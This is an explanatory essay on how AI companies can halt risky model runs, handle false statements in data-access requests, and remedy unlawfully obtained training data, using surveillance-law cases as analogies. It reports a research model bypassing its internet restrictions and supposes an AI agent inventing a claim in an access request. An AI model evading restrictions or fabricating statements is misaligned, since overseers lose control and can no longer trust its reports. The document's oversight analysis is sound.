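Stopping a dangerous system should not require prior approval, and staff should know they are allowed to do it. When an OpenAI research model bypassed its internet restrictions in September 2026, a monitor detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left people confused about whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

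In August OpenAI had already published a rule for its most serious alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good default because no one has to prove there is a danger first.

The company has since introduced Control Room, which can halt a research job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identity number, and the software that runs the model confirms with Control Room whether that job may continue. The job can't ignore an order to stop, because this check happens outside its own code. If Control Room fails, every request is denied. That is sensible for research, but suddenly shutting down a model that a hospital relies on could be more dangerous than letting it run, so the model's developer would need a backup.

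After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI examined its paused jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls and others needed changes first. An independent approver should make such decisions, because the people who want to restart may be losing money every hour. The approver should see evidence of what went wrong and a test of the repair. Restoring the last approved settings isn't enough if those settings caused the problem.

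The freedom to stop a model should not include switching off its safeguards. If an engineer switches off a misuse detector, the model keeps running with less protection. That needs approval in advance, as does any other weakening of the controls.

### Correcting a false statement

Suppose on the third day of the detector repair, the engineer finds that the test behind the request was faulty and the detector catches 88% of the known fraud conversations, not 74%. The engineer should tell the approver that day, even if nobody knows yet how the mistake happened. The approver should then suspend the access and freeze any copies to preserve the evidence while the company checks the true figure. Everyone else who relied on the old figure needs to know.

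The British code on interception tries to prevent such delays. If an agency can't establish all the facts within ten working days of confirming an error, it must send a first notice and estimate when the rest will follow. It must also state when it first suspected the error, which would expose a slow investigation.

An organisation can avoid even this duty by never calling the problem an error. MI5 described its failure to follow data storage rules as a "non-compliance risk", and the Home Office treated this as something that might happen in the future. In *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal compared this with a Canadian case in which the intelligence service had labelled plainly illegal activity a "high legal risk" and weighed it against the benefits. The Canadian judge objected that an illegal act isn't a risk to be balanced.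 An AI company's rules should require staff to report a suspected false statement whether or not anyone has classified it as an error.

### Deciding whether the approval still stands

The US Supreme Court set the main American test in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a rape case. In their warrant application, officers wrote that they had spoken to two of the suspect's co-workers about the clothes he usually wore. The defence wanted the co-workers to testify that those officers had never interviewed them.

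Under the *Franks* test, a defendant gets a hearing by presenting substantial evidence that the officer lied or showed reckless disregard for the truth, and that the false statement was necessary to justify the search. An innocent or merely careless mistake isn't enough. At the hearing, the defendant must show that the officer more likely than not lied or was reckless. If they do, the judge disregards the false statement. If the rest of the application doesn't establish probable cause, the warrant is void and the prosecution can't use what the police found. Lower courts have extended the test to omissions by adding the missing fact and asking whether the application would still justify the search.

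The test is difficult to use in secret cases. A defendant needs evidence of the lie to get a hearing, but the government usually holds that evidence. Ilana Rovner, an American appeals judge, pointed this out in a 2014 surveillance case. An internal approver could avoid the problem by opening the records without waiting for anyone to prove a lie.

In 2013, the English Court of Appeal set out a three-part test for undoing a judgment obtained by fraud. Someone must have been consciously and deliberately dishonest. The dishonest evidence must have been an operative cause of the decision. The court must judge the importance of that evidence by its effect on the original decision, not by asking who would win a new trial with honest evidence. This prevents a liar from keeping a judgment by arguing that the truth would have led to the same result.

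A decision can formally stand even when nobody defends it any more. By the time the Investigatory Powers Tribunal returned to Beth's case in July 2025, MI5 had publicly acknowledged that X was its informant. The tribunal noted that its earlier order on secrecy still formally stood and needed to be set aside.

Both tests for undoing a decision depend partly on the applicant's state of mind. That makes less sense for an access request than for a court deciding whether to free a suspect or reopen a finished lawsuit, because users lose as much privacy through a careless statement as through a lie. Intent should therefore matter mainly for punishment. A company should suspend access over any false statement that might have affected the decision, and delete what the applicant obtained if the correct facts might reasonably have led to a refusal.

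With the detector's true figure of 88%, the approver might have allowed access to only 500 conversations to investigate a drop of three percentage points from August. The approver needs to replace the false 74% with the correct figure, not just cross it out as in *Franks*, because the correct figure weakens the case for access.

### MI5's unlawful warrants

In its 2023 judgment, the tribunal found that MI5 had obtained warrants unlawfully, but refused to cancel them or order MI5 to destroy the data. Liberty and Privacy International argued that courts ordinarily cancel an unlawful warrant, and that the tribunal had ordered the destruction of unlawfully held information in a 2015 case. They also argued that a tribunal weakens its role as a safeguard when it finds unlawful conduct on this scale but leaves the results in place.

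The government argued that a court must refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been the same anyway. The tribunal held that this rule didn't apply to it. It also held that it could not have concluded that the outcome would very probably have been the same, because honest applications would have changed how events developed over several years, and some warrants might have been refused.

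The tribunal nevertheless left the warrants in place, for several reasons. MI5 had been entitled to collect the data, and its failure was keeping a small proportion of it too long. There was no evidence that this had harmed any individual. Destroying everything would have seriously damaged national security, and identifying the affected warrants would have meant searching through years of records. The tribunal also thought that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's intervention in 2019 had already been an effective remedy, and it counted its own published findings as part of that remedy.

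The distinction between collecting data and keeping it too long is persuasive. If an engineer had good grounds to read 2,000 conversations but kept copies for an extra month, deleting the copies would be enough. The argument about the difficulty of searching is more troubling, because it means an organisation may keep unlawful material partly because its records are hard to separate. A company can prevent this by labelling every copy with the approval that allowed it, so that it can find and delete everything obtained under a flawed approval.

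### Discipline and prosecution

Whoever investigates a false statement should be independent of the team that made it. At Google, security teams outside the engineering departments first establish whether improper access was deliberate, accidental or caused by a fault. They can refer extreme cases to the police.

Someone who reports their own honest mistake quickly should normally face no penalty, because otherwise the next person will keep quiet. An employee who is repeatedly careless could lose the right to make requests until they have had training. A deliberate lie justifies dismissal. Under the formula in "Calculating how much a check catches", rare audits require penalties much larger than the gain, which is another reason to improve the audits.

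The investigation has to go beyond whoever signed the request. In the Agent X litigation, the High Court thought it at least arguable that a person who knowingly supplies false information for someone else's witness statement is in contempt of court. The tribunal in Beth's case also wanted to know whether responsibility extended to the lawyers who helped to draft MI5's evidence. In the data case, however, the tribunal declined to single out individuals because the failure was widespread and corporate. When a company fails in this way, senior managers should answer to the board, and every department involved should lose its standing permissions until it has fixed the problem.

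Criminal law may not cover an employee who lies to an internal approver. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the main federal hacking law because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. An engineer with access to every conversation might have the same defence. Narrow credentials restrict what an engineer can open, and they also make prosecution easier. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the engineer's credential covered only 2,000 conversations and they broke into the others.

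If an AI agent invents a claim in a request, the company should suspend that model version's right to apply and re-examine its other requests, since every copy may have the same tendency. The employee who signed the request still has to explain how they checked it.

### When a model has already learned from the data

Deleting wrongly obtained files doesn't undo the training done on them. The company can retrain the misuse detector from the last version trained without those conversations, which may take hours. Retraining a flagship model could be very expensive, and staff may already have used its answers to train other models.

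Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In a 2024 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities said they could order a developer that had used personal data unlawfully to delete its model, depending on the facts and on whether lesser measures would work. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 settlement of authors' claims over pirated books required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but not to delete its models.

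It would be much cheaper to make a model forget particular data, which researchers call unlearning. One method is to split the training data into parts and train a separate small model on each, so that the developer has to retrain only the models whose data is affected. The developer has to plan this in advance, and it can make the combined system less accurate. Other methods adjust a finished model, but they may only hide what it learned. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several of these methods and then retrained the models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data.

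| Remedy | When it is suitable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Return to an earlier version** | The company saved one before it added the data | Later improvements are lost |
| **Retrain without the data** | The model is small, or the data could have planted a dangerous behaviour | Very expensive for a flagship model |
| **Unlearning** | The harm is limited, and independent testers can try to recover the information | The information may still be in the model |
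| **Keep the model and pay compensation** | The data had little effect and the model does not reveal it | The company may still profit from the breach |
| **Withdraw the model** | It reveals private data or may contain a backdoor, and nobody can repair it safely | Users lose a service they may depend on |

The argument for keeping a model resembles the argument for leaving MI5's warrants in place. The case against destroying the result grows stronger the more useful it is and the harder it is to separate from the data. A developer could exploit this by training quickly and admitting the problem later. To prevent this, the approver can require the developer to save a copy of the model before adding a new source of data, and to record every model later trained on that data. Before training starts, the developer should also commit in writing to go back to the saved copy if the approval is found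 to have rested on a false statement.
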